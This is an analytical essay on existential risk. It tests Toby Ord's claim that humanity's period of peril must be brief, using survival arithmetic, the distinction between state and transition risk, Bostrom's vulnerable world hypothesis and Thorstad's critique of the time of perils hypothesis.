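The Earth will remain habitable for roughly another billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have a 90 percent chance of lasting that long at a constant level of risk, the risk would have to be about 1 in 95 million per century. That is about 9,500 times lower than Ord's estimate of the natural risk, so returning to the level of danger that people faced before 1945 would not be enough. Humanity would also have to protect itself from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards.

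## Must the dangerous period be short, one way or another?

Ord thinks the Precipice can end in only two ways, and he expects one of them to happen within a few hundred years. People may bring the risk down far enough for humanity to last, or they may destroy themselves.

The claim that the period will be short depends on arithmetic and on the risk staying high throughout. To show that it can end in only two ways, one would have to rule out any other outcome.

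### What the arithmetic proves

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is at least *r* in every century until the period ends. The period can last more than *n* centuries only if humanity gets through *n* of them without a catastrophe, so the chance that it lasts that long is at most (1 − *r*)^*n*. The chance is lower if the period could also end earlier because humanity reaches safety.

If *r* is 1 in 6, the chance that the period lasts more than twenty centuries is under 3 percent. The chance that it has ended reaches 95 percent after about seventeen centuries. That is a generous reading of "a small number of centuries", but it is still short compared with the 2,000 centuries of human history.

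The proof doesn't require any forecast of what people will do, so it can't show which ending is more likely. Suppose each century carries a 1 in 6 risk of catastrophe, and people who survive the century have some fixed chance of having reached lasting safety by its end.

| Survivors' chance of reaching safety in a century | Average length of the period | Chance that it lasts more than five centuries | Chance that it ends in safety |
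|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 centuries | 40 percent | zero |
| 1 in 10 | 4 centuries | 24 percent | 33 percent |
| 1 in 5 | 3 centuries | 13 percent | 50 percent |
| 1 in 2 | 1.7 centuries | 1 percent | 71 percent |

The period is short in every row, even the one where safety is impossible and humanity is certain to destroy itself. If the risk stays at 1 in 6 per century until humanity reaches safety, Ord's belief that people will probably come through requires the survivors of each century to have a better than 1 in 5 chance of reaching it. People cause the greatest risks, which is a good reason to think this chance isn't zero, but it doesn't show that the chance is above 1 in 5.

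### Endings that fit neither description

In Ord's good ending, people themselves reduce the risk to a sustainable level. He calls humanity's survival "a choice humanity will make". But the risk could also fall without such a choice, and it could rise again afterwards.

Another possibility is that the risk was never high, in which case humanity could carry on as it is for thousands of years. Ord allows for this, because he makes his conclusion conditional on his estimates being roughly right.

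People living through such a future could easily mistake it for success in reducing the risk. Someone who considers a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century and one of 1 in 100 equally likely starts with an average estimate of about 9 percent. After ten centuries without a catastrophe, the probability of the higher figure falls to about 15 percent and the estimate to about 3 percent, although nobody has done anything to reduce the risk. People would probably credit any institution founded in the meantime to protect humanity.

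The risk may also swing between high and low. Rivalry between great powers, for example, comes and goes. Suppose that one century in every ten carries a risk of 1 in 6 and each of the others a risk of 1 in 1,000. Humanity would have an 83 percent chance of surviving a thousand years, and its chance of survival would fall to one half after three to four thousand years.

The centuries with a 1 in 6 risk would still be few, because humanity would be unlikely to survive many of them. But they would be spread over a much longer era, so people in a quiet century might reasonably think the Precipice was over when more dangerous centuries lay ahead.

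Stagnation could lower the risk too, because dangers that depend on future technology would never arrive if invention stopped. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage would remain, along with whatever danger comes from present-day biology. Ord's figures for the first three add up to 0.3 percent. If the risk stayed at that level every century, the chance of survival would fall to one half after about 23,000 years.

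It is unclear whether Ord would call this a success. He regards technology as essential to humanity's long-term potential, so permanent stagnation might itself be an existential catastrophe. Stagnation lasting five centuries would only postpone the danger.

Losing technology could have the same effect. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines a history in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to set off a nuclear explosion. Governments might ban research in nuclear physics, but the method would leak or scientists abroad would discover it. They might confiscate glass, metal or batteries, but could never collect all of them.

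In the more pessimistic version of the story, law and order break down, and factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more. That ends the danger only for a time, because the survivors would pass on what they knew and could use it again once they had relearned how to make sheet glass and electric generators. Even if they forgot, physicists would eventually rediscover it.

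A collapse followed by a recovery fits neither of Ord's endings. People would not have brought the risk under control, and under his definition a new dark age is not an existential catastrophe if they eventually come out of it. The recovered civilisation would then face the same danger again. If each cycle included three centuries at a risk of 1 in 6 per century, and the dark ages were safe, humanity would have a 58 percent chance of surviving one cycle and an 11 percent chance of surviving four. With long dark ages in between, four cycles might take ten thousand years.

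A permanent oppressive regime is harder to classify. A world government that watched everybody might prevent both nuclear war and engineered pandemics. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, Ord described "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime gained global power and enslaved people, and said that this could permanently destroy humanity's potential. On his definition, that would be an existential catastrophe. It therefore belongs with the futures in which humanity destroys itself, and the list of endings is still complete, but "we destroy ourselves" is a misleading description of a future in which billions of people may still be alive.

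Such a regime might also begin as an attempt to reach the good ending. Bostrom argues that a general ability to protect the world from easily made weapons of mass destruction would require much stronger policing and global governance than exist today. Humanity might gain or lose control of its destiny through a government with those powers, depending on how the government treated people and whether they could ever replace it.

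Ord sees this danger, and told Fitch that institutions determined never to fail might overreach and reduce humanity's potential "without us even recognizing it". If the regime collapsed after three centuries, it would fit neither ending, because the risk would have been low for a while and would then probably rise again.

### A danger that people face once

In all these cases, the 1 in 6 risk recurs every century until something changes. But humanity may run much of that risk only once, and in that case the arithmetic doesn't apply.

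Bostrom seems to have introduced the distinction between state risks and transition risks in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Ord uses it in *The Precipice*. A state risk comes from being in a situation and adds up for as long as the situation lasts. A transition risk comes from moving into a new situation, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes.

EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, since an impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. Its clearest example of a transition risk, which it also calls a step risk, is artificial intelligence, because people will create machines more capable than themselves for the first time only once.

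The atomic bomb brought both kinds of risk. The possibility that the first test would ignite the atmosphere was a transition risk that was over within moments, while nuclear war is a state risk that has been accumulating for 81 years.

A transition risk is faced only once, so "unsustainable" is the wrong word for it. A patient who needs one operation with a 1 in 6 chance of death has good reason to be afraid, but her chance of surviving twenty such operations is irrelevant. If Ord's 1 in 6 is a risk of this kind, the dangerous period is short because the transition is short, and it would be just as short if the risk were 1 in a million.

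The passage also need not come soon. If people postponed advanced AI for five centuries, they would still face its risk only once, and better preparation might have made that risk smaller. State risks are a reason to hurry, because each extra century adds to the total. For transition risks, according to an EA Forum post, there is no general presumption for or against delay. People could therefore put off a dangerous transition for a very long time, provided the state risks in the meantime were small.

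Ord uses images of both a state and a transition. In the book, he writes that humanity can "pull back from the precipice", which suits a dangerous state that people can leave. But he told Fitch that he doesn't think of the precipice as a cliff to pull back from. He pictures a transition, in which humanity has to walk along a narrow ledge, with a steep drop on one side, to reach the other end.

An argument on the EA Forum suggests that most existential risk comes from transitions, on the grounds that natural risks are typically state risks, while human-made risks are much larger and more often transition risks. This is hasty, because nuclear war is human-made and plainly a state risk. Engineered pandemics are probably a state risk too, since the danger lasts for as long as people can make new diseases and can't stop them from spreading.

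Ord's estimates for the separate dangers are better evidence. AI makes up more than half of his total, so most of the risk is probably transition risk even if every other danger is a state risk. Nobody can say which kind the unforeseen dangers are.

The next table shows how much this matters. The risk this century is 1 in 6 in every row, and the rows differ only in how much of that risk recurs.

| What recurs after this century | Risk in each later century | Chance of surviving ten centuries | Survival odds reach 50 percent |
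|---|---|---|---|
| Every danger | 1 in 6 | 16 percent | after 3.8 centuries |
| Every danger except AI | 9 percent | 36 percent | after 6.4 centuries |
| The older dangers and a little of the rest | 1 percent | 76 percent | after 52 centuries |
| Only nuclear war, climate change and environmental damage | 0.3 percent | 81 percent | after 171 centuries |
| Nothing | zero | 83 percent | never |

Treating AI as a one-time transition makes little difference by itself. If every other risk on Ord's list recurs, humanity's chance of survival still falls to one half within seven centuries. The argument for a short period fails only if the next three largest risks, engineered pandemics and two vaguer categories, also mostly go away by themselves or were never as large as he thinks.

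### "By 2100" and "per century"

All five rows are compatible with Ord's estimate, because he made it for one century. The survival formula requires a rate that applies to every century in the forecast, which a figure for "this century" or "by 2100" doesn't provide.

Ord puts the risk "this century" at 1 in 6 and, within a few lines, writes that humanity cannot survive many centuries "with risk like this". The second statement follows from the first only if a substantial part of the risk recurs in later centuries.

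Thorstad ran into the same difficulty. In a forum post presenting his argument, he defined existential risk pessimism as the claim that per-century risk is very high, and he cited Ord and the 2008 conference as examples. A commenter objected that both had given estimates for the present century only, and doubted that the people behind those numbers would expect a risk of about 20 percent in an average century, given that humanity had survived until then. The discussion also brought up Ord's estimate that humanity has about an even chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, which would be impossible if the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century.

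Thorstad accepted that his wording was misleading. In his first draft he had defined pessimism as a view about this century, but he then had to keep repeating his assumption of constant risk, which made the paper clumsy and gave away its conclusion too early. Readers had complained about both definitions. The commenter suggested that he present constant high risk as a view someone might hold, without attributing it to Ord. Thorstad agreed that many pessimists expect the risk to fall, and said his paper could be read as an argument that pessimists probably should.

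Ord gives humanity a 5 in 6 chance of surviving this century and an even chance of never suffering a catastrophe. This means that if humanity survives this century, it has a 3 in 5 chance of avoiding catastrophe from then on, which leaves a 40 percent risk for all later centuries combined. At 1 in 6 per century, the total risk would reach 40 percent in less than three centuries. So Ord can't think the risk will stay at 1 in 6 per century. He uses 1 in 6 as a rate only to show what would happen if the danger didn't fall.

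Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, states the distinction more exactly. Period risk is the chance of a catastrophe in one stretch of time, such as a century. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over a longer interval. If the period risk is a constant *r* per century, the cumulative risk over *N* centuries is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*.

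He uses the formula against a claim Bostrom made in 2013. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, and concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. That cut is to cumulative risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to be below about 2 in a million per century, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. Thorstad adds that people alive now can do something about the risk in nearby centuries but probably very little about the risk a million centuries from now.

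The formula treats existential risks as repeated, so it doesn't fit a risk that people run only once. Suppose the transition to advanced AI carries a 1 in 10 existential risk and nothing else threatens humanity. If the transition happens in the first century, the cumulative risk is 10 percent over that century and still 10 percent over ten million centuries. Halving that risk would raise humanity's chance of surviving to any later date from 90 percent to 95 percent. People could therefore affect the far future without having to control anything that happens then.

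The people who survived would still face other dangers. If every later century carried a 1 in 6 risk, halving the AI risk would raise the chance of surviving ten more centuries only from 14.5 to 15.3 percent.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

The passage to advanced AI may not be the last of its kind. Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent something.

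Bostrom counts the atomic bomb as a grey ball. Building one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult to produce, and he attributes that difficulty to luck. With every later invention, he writes, "we reach into the urn anew".

Each draw is a transition, but if a civilisation never stops inventing, the series of draws is a state, with a rate of risk. Suppose each century brings ten dangerous inventions, each with a 1.8 percent chance of ending humanity. The risk is then about 1 in 6 per century, and the formula for a constant risk applies again.

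A single invention can also create a lasting danger. In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability opens when people discover a dangerous capability and closes when they develop a protective technology or lose the capability. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently. He thinks full protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, nothing reliably makes countries cooperate on global problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis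 is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He adds that, even if it is true, the world could avoid devastation by leaving the default condition in time.

The hypothesis gives Ord only partial support. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could probably recover from either, so it might discover several technologies that cause such devastation without suffering an existential catastrophe. Bostrom mentions a stronger version about existential catastrophe but sets it aside. Neither version includes a date or a probability per century, so even someone who accepts the hypothesis cannot derive a figure like 1 in 6 from it.

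In a passage that *What is existential security* quotes, Ord suggests that the number of new human-made risks may be limited, because humanity may reach a technological ceiling. The total risk from new inventions would then depend on how many dangerous ones there are, not on how many centuries pass. If each carried a 1 in 10 risk, like Ord's estimate for AI, humanity would have a 73 percent chance of getting through three, 48 percent for seven and 12 percent for twenty. If people were equally careful either way, inventing faster would shorten the dangerous period without changing these chances.

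Nobody knows how many dangerous passages remain. Ord has identified only two technologies since 1945, biotechnology and AI, that he thinks each carry a risk above 1 in 100 over a century, and both figures are forecasts. This is weak evidence that one or two more like them will appear every century. Ord does expect more, and told Fitch that risks will start to arise "at an ever greater pace" because they stem from humanity's increasing power.

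If many dangerous inventions are still to come and nothing else changes, the danger recurs and the period must be short. If few are left, most of Ord's 1 in 6 is a risk that humanity runs only once. Evidence that many are still to come would therefore best support Ord's claim that the period can't last, but it would also mean that humanity is less likely to survive them all.

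## Does a long future imply a brief peril, or does the argument assume it?

If humanity faced a 1 in 6 risk in every century, its chance of lasting another hundred centuries would be about 1 in 83 million. Anyone who believes that the risk is that high now, and that people will still be around in ten thousand years, has to believe that the danger will pass fairly soon. Some defenders of the time of perils hypothesis reason this way.

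The inference from a long future to a brief peril is sound. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a paper written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reaches the matching result that humanity could survive indefinitely if the risk fell fast enough. It adds that nobody knows enough to draw up a sensible mortality table for the species.

But the conclusion depends on the future being long, and nobody knows that it will be. A habitable planet makes a long future possible without making it likely.

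The strength of the inference also depends on how high the risk is and how long the future lasts. At 1 in 100 per century, Ord's estimate for the twentieth century, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a hundred centuries, so surviving that long would be weak evidence that the risk had ever fallen. Lasting a billion years would require a risk far below even the natural one.

The inference does limit what a person can consistently believe. Suppose someone is sure that every century of the peril, including this one, carries a 1 in 6 risk, and gives humanity an even chance of a long future. A peril of ten centuries or fewer leaves a survival chance of at most 0.833, and a longer one leaves at most 0.135. If *p* is her probability that the peril lasts ten centuries or fewer, then 0.833*p* + 0.135(1 − *p*) must be at least 0.5, so *p* must be at least 0.52. She must therefore think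 the peril will probably end within a thousand years. But she could equally restore consistency by lowering her estimate of the chance of a long future, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which belief she should change.

### Three possible futures

Someone might start by considering three futures equally likely. In a lasting peril, the risk is 1 in 6 per century forever. In a brief peril, it is 1 in 6 per century for three centuries and 1 in 10,000 after that. In a safe world, it has always been 1 in 10,000 and always will be.

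Humanity's chance of lasting a hundred centuries is 1 in 83 million in the lasting peril, 57 percent in the brief peril and 99 percent in the safe world. If humanity does last that long, the probability of each scenario is its starting probability times its chance of survival, divided by the sum of those products for all three. For the brief peril this is 0.191 divided by 0.521, or 37 percent. The safe world has a probability of 63 percent, and the lasting peril's is close to zero.

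| Future | At the start | If the future is long | If there is evidence of danger now | If both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting peril | 33 percent | practically zero | 49 percent | practically zero |
| Brief peril | 33 percent | 37 percent | 49 percent | 92 percent |
| Safe world | 33 percent | 63 percent | 2 percent | 8 percent |

Learning that humanity has a long future would count against the idea of a precipice. It would lower the probability that the present risk is high from 67 percent to 37 percent, because humanity is more likely to survive a hundred centuries if it was never in much danger.

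Only evidence about the present can count against the safe world. The table assumes that such evidence, drawn from near misses or the state of biotechnology, is 20 times as likely if the risk is high now as if it is low. This reduces the probability of the safe world to about 2 percent and lowers the probability of a long future from 52 percent to 30 percent. Evidence that we are in peril now therefore weakens the premise of a long future, from which the argument infers that the peril is brief.

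With both pieces of information, the probability of a brief peril reaches 92 percent, but that figure applies only to someone who already knows that people will be alive in ten thousand years. For everyone else, the previous column applies, where the brief and the lasting peril are exactly equally likely, as they were at the start. The 92 percent therefore doesn't show that the peril will probably be brief.

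The factor of 20 is invented, and nobody knows the true value. With a factor of 3, the probability of a brief peril would rise to only 63 percent, even if the future were known to be long.

Waiting would not help for a long time either, because the hypotheses of a brief and a lasting peril have identical predictions for three centuries. Humanity's survival to 2300 could not favour one over the other. A commenter on the essay *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* makes the general point that when two hypotheses fit everything observed so far equally well, the ratio of their likelihoods is 1, and Bayes' theorem leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The commenter was replying to a reader who thought that the everyday world already holds more than enough information for an ideal reasoner to overcome any starting opinion about AI catastrophe.

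The reader has a point, because real hypotheses are more detailed than the ones in the table. Someone who expects a brief peril presumably expects it for a reason, such as better control of dangerous pathogens, and people could look for the consequences of that reason well before 2300. What they found would be evidence about the mechanism, and the length of the future would not be part of that evidence.

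### A risk that only seems to fall

Survival can also lower the estimate of a risk that is actually constant. If the risk per century is constant and equally likely to be 1 in 6 or 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is 8.3 percent this century but 2.3 percent per century after ten centuries of survival.

Surviving a century lowers the estimate of a constant risk whatever the starting beliefs, as long as there is some uncertainty about the risk. If *m* is the average of the possible risks and *V* is their variance (a measure of how spread out they are), the average after one century of survival is *m* − *V*/(1 − *m*), which is less than *m* because uncertainty makes *V* positive. In the example, the average drops from 8.3 to 7.6 percent after one century, to 0.4 percent after twenty, and to little more than 1 in 10,000 after fifty.

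On a graph, this would look much like a time of perils, with several centuries of high risk followed by a long calm. But in each of the two possible worlds, the risk stays constant from century to century.

A thought experiment in the forum discussion *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* depends on this effect. A participant asked readers to imagine waking from cryogenic sleep in the 41st century, and whether, before learning anything about the new world, they would expect it to be as dangerous as the 21st. Most people would probably say no. Another participant replied that the story already assumes that humanity survived, and that people who survive an apparently high risk for a long time usually find that it was lower than it seemed.

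If a brief peril and a lasting one are equally likely at the start, someone who goes to sleep today should give even odds that the peril will ever end. If they wake up twenty centuries later, they should be 96 percent confident that it is over. Their confidence rises because they woke up, and they don't have that evidence today.

### Who assumes a long future?

People use the time of perils hypothesis to show that humanity may have a vast future worth protecting, even though the risk is high now. If they also cite that vast future to show that the peril must end, their argument is circular.

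Thorstad treated 1 in 10,000 per century as a low risk for the time after the peril. In the forum discussion of Thorstad's argument, a commenter pointed out that at this rate humanity would have practically no chance of lasting ten billion years, and wrote, "This feels quite absurd to me." That result is absurd only to someone who already thinks humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting that long.

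*Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a forum comment on another model, makes a similar complaint. That model also had a floor of 1 in 10,000 below which the risk could never fall. If the floor applied to each year, humanity's chance of surviving a million years after the peril would be about 1 in 10^43. The comment objects that this "basically amounts to assuming that long-lived technologically advanced civilization is impossible." If the floor applied to each century instead, the chance would be 37 percent.

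Both complaints are partly right. A modeller who assumes that risk can never fall below some level above zero has ruled out a very long future by assumption, which is no better than assuming one. The fair response is to give some probability to a risk that keeps falling. That probability should depend on what causes the risk, not on how attractive a long future would be.

Thorstad replied that in most models humanity has a chance of surviving for ever only if the risk keeps falling exponentially or faster, and at a high enough rate, so anyone who expects this should name a mechanism. The mathematical requirement is milder than he suggested, although a slower decline would still need a cause. If the risk were 1 in 6 this century, a quarter of that in the next, a ninth of it in the third and so on, the chance of surviving for ever would be about 75 percent, even though this decline is slower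 than any exponential one.

The commenter argued that a larger population should be harder to wipe out, because each extra group of people is another chance for someone to survive. The commenter added that engineers routinely make failures thousands of times rarer by adding resources, and that civilisation is actively trying not to collapse. But the commenter recognised that the chances of survival may not be independent. If a single person who wants to destroy everyone can do it, a larger population increases the risk.

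None of these reasons assumes that the future will be long, though one depends on the possibility that it will be. The commenter suggested that a civilisation would spend more on safety the more it had to lose, so the prospect of a vast future could reduce the risk. This isn't circular, because people can work to protect a vast future even if it never comes.

Other versions of the argument also avoid assuming a long future. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in the online entry *Time of perils*, says the risk of existential catastrophe probably approaches zero within a few centuries "if civilization survives". The phrase resembles the "if" in the conditional inference, but Shulman bases his case on causes, beginning with wealth and technology that would protect people from every natural disaster. His claims about these causes may be wrong and need separate examination, but someone could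 accept them while doubting that civilisation will survive.

Ord's claim that the Precipice must end in safety or destruction doesn't assume a long future either, since it would hold even if humanity were soon destroyed. He gives humanity an even chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, which implies that the risk will fall. But that forecast rests partly on his judgement that people will bring the risk down, so using it as evidence that the peril will be brief would be circular.

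### Will more powerful technology bring more risk?

The conditional inference can't show that the risk will fall, and the usual grounds for worry suggest that it will rise. Thorstad (2022) argued in the working paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that if powerful technology makes the risk high now, the still more powerful technology of later centuries should raise it further. He repeats the objection in *High risk, low reward*.

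Few people who worry about existential risk would dispute the premise. In the review *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that new breakthroughs will probably make more devastating weapons possible and easier to use effectively. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that new technology could also cause accidental disasters, or speed up environmental damage until the planet was uninhabitable.

Ord's figures illustrate what a simple extrapolation would mean. His odds of catastrophe rise about 20-fold between the twentieth century and this one, from 1:99 to 1:5. Another increase of that size would put the odds for the next century at about 4:1, a risk of 80 percent, and give humanity about a 17 percent chance of getting through both this century and the next. Thorstad's objection concerns the direction of the trend, and he doesn't claim that risk will rise this much. Hardly anyone believes it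 will.

If anything, the objection strengthens Ord's argument for a short period, because a rising risk would end the period sooner. But it weakens the hope that the period will end safely. The three futures in the table also leave out one in which the risk starts at 1 in 6 and climbs. If that future is added and all four are equally likely at the start, the probability of the brief peril falls from 49 percent to 33 percent, because the evidence of present danger supports the climbing risk just as strongly.

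The objection extrapolates from a short period, and one of the best-known dangers doesn't fit it. Nuclear arsenals have shrunk since 1986, while technology has advanced enormously. Ord thinks the total risk has still gone up, because biotechnology and AI have added new dangers faster than the old one receded. But technology also produces defences, such as vaccines, and it is unclear whether defences or weapons will improve faster. So the objection doesn't prove that the risk will rise, but it does show that we can't conclude the risk is temporary just because it is high.

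### Is the time of perils less likely than its rivals?

One participant in the forum discussion thought that Thorstad was asking too much. The time of perils hypothesis looks like a strange coincidence, with the risk high just now and low before and after. But every alternative is strange too. The participant listed four:

- The risk is not high this century, and estimates like Ord's are wrong.
- The risk has always been high and always will be.
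- The risk was low in the past, is high now and will stay high until humanity dies out.
- The risk was low in the past, is high now and will be low again.

Thorstad addresses his argument to people who think the risk is high, so it sets aside the possibility that the estimates are wrong. Humanity's long survival is hard to reconcile with the risk having always been high. That leaves a permanent rise or a temporary one. A temporary rise is surprising almost entirely because it implies that the risk is high now, and a permanent rise implies the same. The participant saw no reason to consider a permanent rise much more likely, and wanted strong arguments for it before giving a temporary rise less than a 10 percent chance, let alone 1 in 100,000.

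The participant also compared humanity's position with dangers to a single person's life. A bullet that misses leaves the target as safe as before. An infectious disease raises the risk of death for a while, and then the patient recovers. In Russian roulette, the risk climbs with each pull of the trigger until the player dies or stops. The participant found it very odd that a danger would stay as high as 1 in 4 for many periods in a row, which not even prisoners on death row face.

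This last comparison is weaker than it looks. An untreatable cancer can carry a high risk of death every month until the patient dies. Such cases seem rare partly because they don't last long, which is another effect of survival. The comparisons also count against the more ambitious forms of the hypothesis, as the participant saw. People who recover from an illness return to roughly their old risk of death and rarely drop far below it, whereas humanity's risk would have to drop far below its old level for a very long future.

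Another participant answered that the temporary rise is a much broader category than the hypothesis Thorstad was attacking, which needs the peril to be short and the later risk to be very low. A peril of forty centuries, or a fall to 1 in 100, would also count as temporary but wouldn't meet those conditions. Risk can also change over time in many ways. If it follows a steady trend, it will keep rising. If it swings up and down, high-risk centuries will keep returning, even if the risk is low for long stretches. If large changes happen suddenly and rarely, the present high level will probably persist, since another large change is unlikely soon. All three patterns are close to the permanent rise.

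The first participant conceded that leaving out the swings had been "a pretty large mistake", but still denied that starting assumptions alone could make the time of perils hypothesis extremely improbable. Another suggestion in the exchange was that technology probably has an upper limit, in which case even a risk that changes at random would eventually settle down, though it might settle at a high or a low level.

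Listing possible futures didn't settle this exchange and can't, because the probability it gives depends on how finely the list is divided. If the future is split into "high" and "low" risk, a fall in risk gets a probability of one half. If it is split by how risk changes over time, a fall might get a fifth, and less if the fall must be early, deep and permanent. The exchange shows only that someone who already accepts that the risk is high shouldn't dismiss a later fall as far-fetched or assume it by default.

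### Why a small probability may be enough

The dispute matters in practice because, in Thorstad's model, reducing a high risk is worth far more if the peril is short and the later risk low. If the risk is *r* in each of *N* dangerous centuries, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth roughly *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *f* × *S*, where *S* is the value of the safe future that follows. If the risk is 20 percent per century during the peril and 1 in 10,000 afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life if the peril lasts two centuries, about 27 if it lasts ten and 3 if it lasts twenty. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and can expect a long life if she survives, with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first has a 64 percent chance of survival and good reason to work hard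 at improving it. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

These numbers suggest an answer to Thorstad that doesn't require the time of perils hypothesis to be probable. If the risk is constant for ever, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only a tenth of a century, whether the constant risk is high or low. If the peril lasts two centuries, the same cut is worth 160 centuries, or 1,600 times as much. So even a 1 in 1,600 chance of that future adds as much to the cut's expected value as the constant-risk case does. If the later risk were 1 in 100 million per century, a one in a million chance would add 16 times as much as the constant-risk case.

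This kind of argument is not circular, because it does not claim that the peril will be brief. It recommends acting as though the peril might be brief, because action matters most in that case. Thorstad accepted the arithmetic, agreeing in the discussion that a one-in-a-million probability for a strong version of the hypothesis would, on many assumptions, give work on existential risk astronomical value.

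One of Thorstad's answers is that the case for longtermism also depends on other uncertain claims. Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do, may start out thinking that their best projects are 10^15 times as good as the best ways of helping people now. Giving the time of perils hypothesis a probability of 1 in 100,000 cuts that advantage to 10^10. Doubts about the right ethical theory reduce it further, as does the possibility that the future will be bad. Thorstad doesn't think that any one of these doubts defeats longtermism, but he suspects that enough of them together might.

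Another answer is that most of the probability may belong to weaker versions of the hypothesis. The risk might fall ten-thousandfold within two centuries, stay low for a while and then rise sharply from time to time. He saw no reason to think that today's destructive technologies are the last we will invent, or that today's reckless leaders are the last to control them. If one century in every fifty after the peril carried a risk of 1 in 6, the safe period would be worth about 290 centuries instead of 10,000, and the value of the action would fall from 160 centuries to fewer than five.

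Thorstad also said that, without an argument for the hypothesis, he would give it a probability of less than one in a million, and perhaps less than one in a billion. According to the hypothesis, risk has recently risen and is still rising, but will soon drop until it is almost unnoticeable and stay there for ever. Few quantities in nature behave like that. One commenter thought even 1 in 100,000 was much too low and proposed a bet. Thorstad would pay $2,000 if he came to think within ten years that the hypothesis was more likely than not, and would win $1 if he didn't.

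A probability of one in a billion is hard to defend, because people worry about existential risk and try to reduce it, and they have occasionally driven a danger to zero and kept it there, as they did with smallpox. To be that sure that this couldn't happen with existential risk, Thorstad would need to know far more about coming centuries than anyone does. But his demand for a permanent fall to a very low level is fair, because the argument yields huge values only if risk falls that way. The lower the later risk is assumed to be, the smaller the probability the argument needs, but the less likely it is that risk will really fall that far. Arithmetic can't settle which of these two probabilities shrinks faster.

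Anyone who averages over several possible futures has to work out the value of cutting risk in each one before averaging. Suppose someone gives even odds to a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century and a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 per century. Their average risk for this century is 8.3 percent, and their average future is about 5,000 centuries. Multiplying those averages would make cutting this century's risk by a tenth worth more than forty centuries, but the correct value is a tenth of a century. The mistake is to combine the high risk of the dangerous world, which has little future to save, with the long future of the safe world, which has almost no risk to cut.

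### How far the choice of model decides the answer

Even a perfect estimate of the risk this century wouldn't settle how likely a catastrophe is within a thousand years, because it would leave open a wide range of possible risks in later centuries.

In a 2026 preprint, Sepulveda-Jimenez uses statistical models to study the probability that civilisation will suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, and calls the question "deliberately ill-posed". The preprint compares three kinds of model. The first describes a time of perils. In the second, civilisation moves at random between a set of states and could be ended by whichever of several dangers strikes first. In the third, the risk depends on how technological capability and governance develop and affect each other.

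Sepulveda-Jimenez began with a range of plausible values for the risks and tied the natural risk to the limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from humanity's survival. Sepulveda-Jimenez then updated the other values using the forecasts of extinction by 2100 that experts and superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament. The median estimate of the risk of collapse over 1,000 years then ranged from about 1 percent to about 49 percent across models. This spread was wider than the uncertainty within any single model and came almost entirely from the choice of model.

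The preprint also includes a parameter for how closely extinction forecasts track the collapse its models describe. The data barely moved this parameter from its starting value, so we can't tell from the forecasts how well they measure that collapse. Of all the quantities involved, only natural risk had a firm empirical basis. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that any single figure for existential risk over such a long period mainly reflects the structure the modeller chose beforehand and shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

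That conclusion is convincing as far as the forecasts go, because they end in 2100 and can't determine the shape of the risk over the following nine centuries. But there may be good reasons outside the forecasts to prefer one shape over the others. The range may also be a little exaggerated. The 1 percent comes from a version labelled "post-alignment". If the label means that people have already made advanced AI safe, that version starts from a better position than the others, and part of the gap between 1 and 49 percent reflects different circumstances rather than different models.

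## What independent reasons are there to expect the risk to fall?

A risk of 1 in 6 per century would have to fall about 24-fold to give humanity an even chance of lasting another ten thousand years. It would have to fall nearly 1,700-fold to reach 1 in 10,000 per century, the lowest rate Thorstad considers for the time after the current period of peril. Anyone who expects falls of this size needs to identify a cause. Writers have suggested that people will become wiser or richer, that they will settle other planets, or that advanced AI will protect them. People have also already brought a few dangers under control.

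### Growing wiser

Ord, like Sagan, blames the danger on the gap between humanity's power and its wisdom. He suggests treating humanity as a single agent that is still young and could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience, compassion and unity. A civilisation can have virtues that most of its members lack. For example, a country of impatient people can still provide for the coming decades through a constitution or a pension fund. Humanity might therefore become more careful without any change in human character.

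Ord's main ground for hope is that people cause the greatest risks and can therefore reduce them. Governments could end the danger of nuclear war by agreement, but not the danger of a supervolcano. But people also cause murder, and no society has ever ended it. By the criminologist Manuel Eisner's estimates, England's annual homicide rate fell roughly twentyfold over some six centuries, from about 23 per 100,000 people in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries to about 1 in the twentieth.

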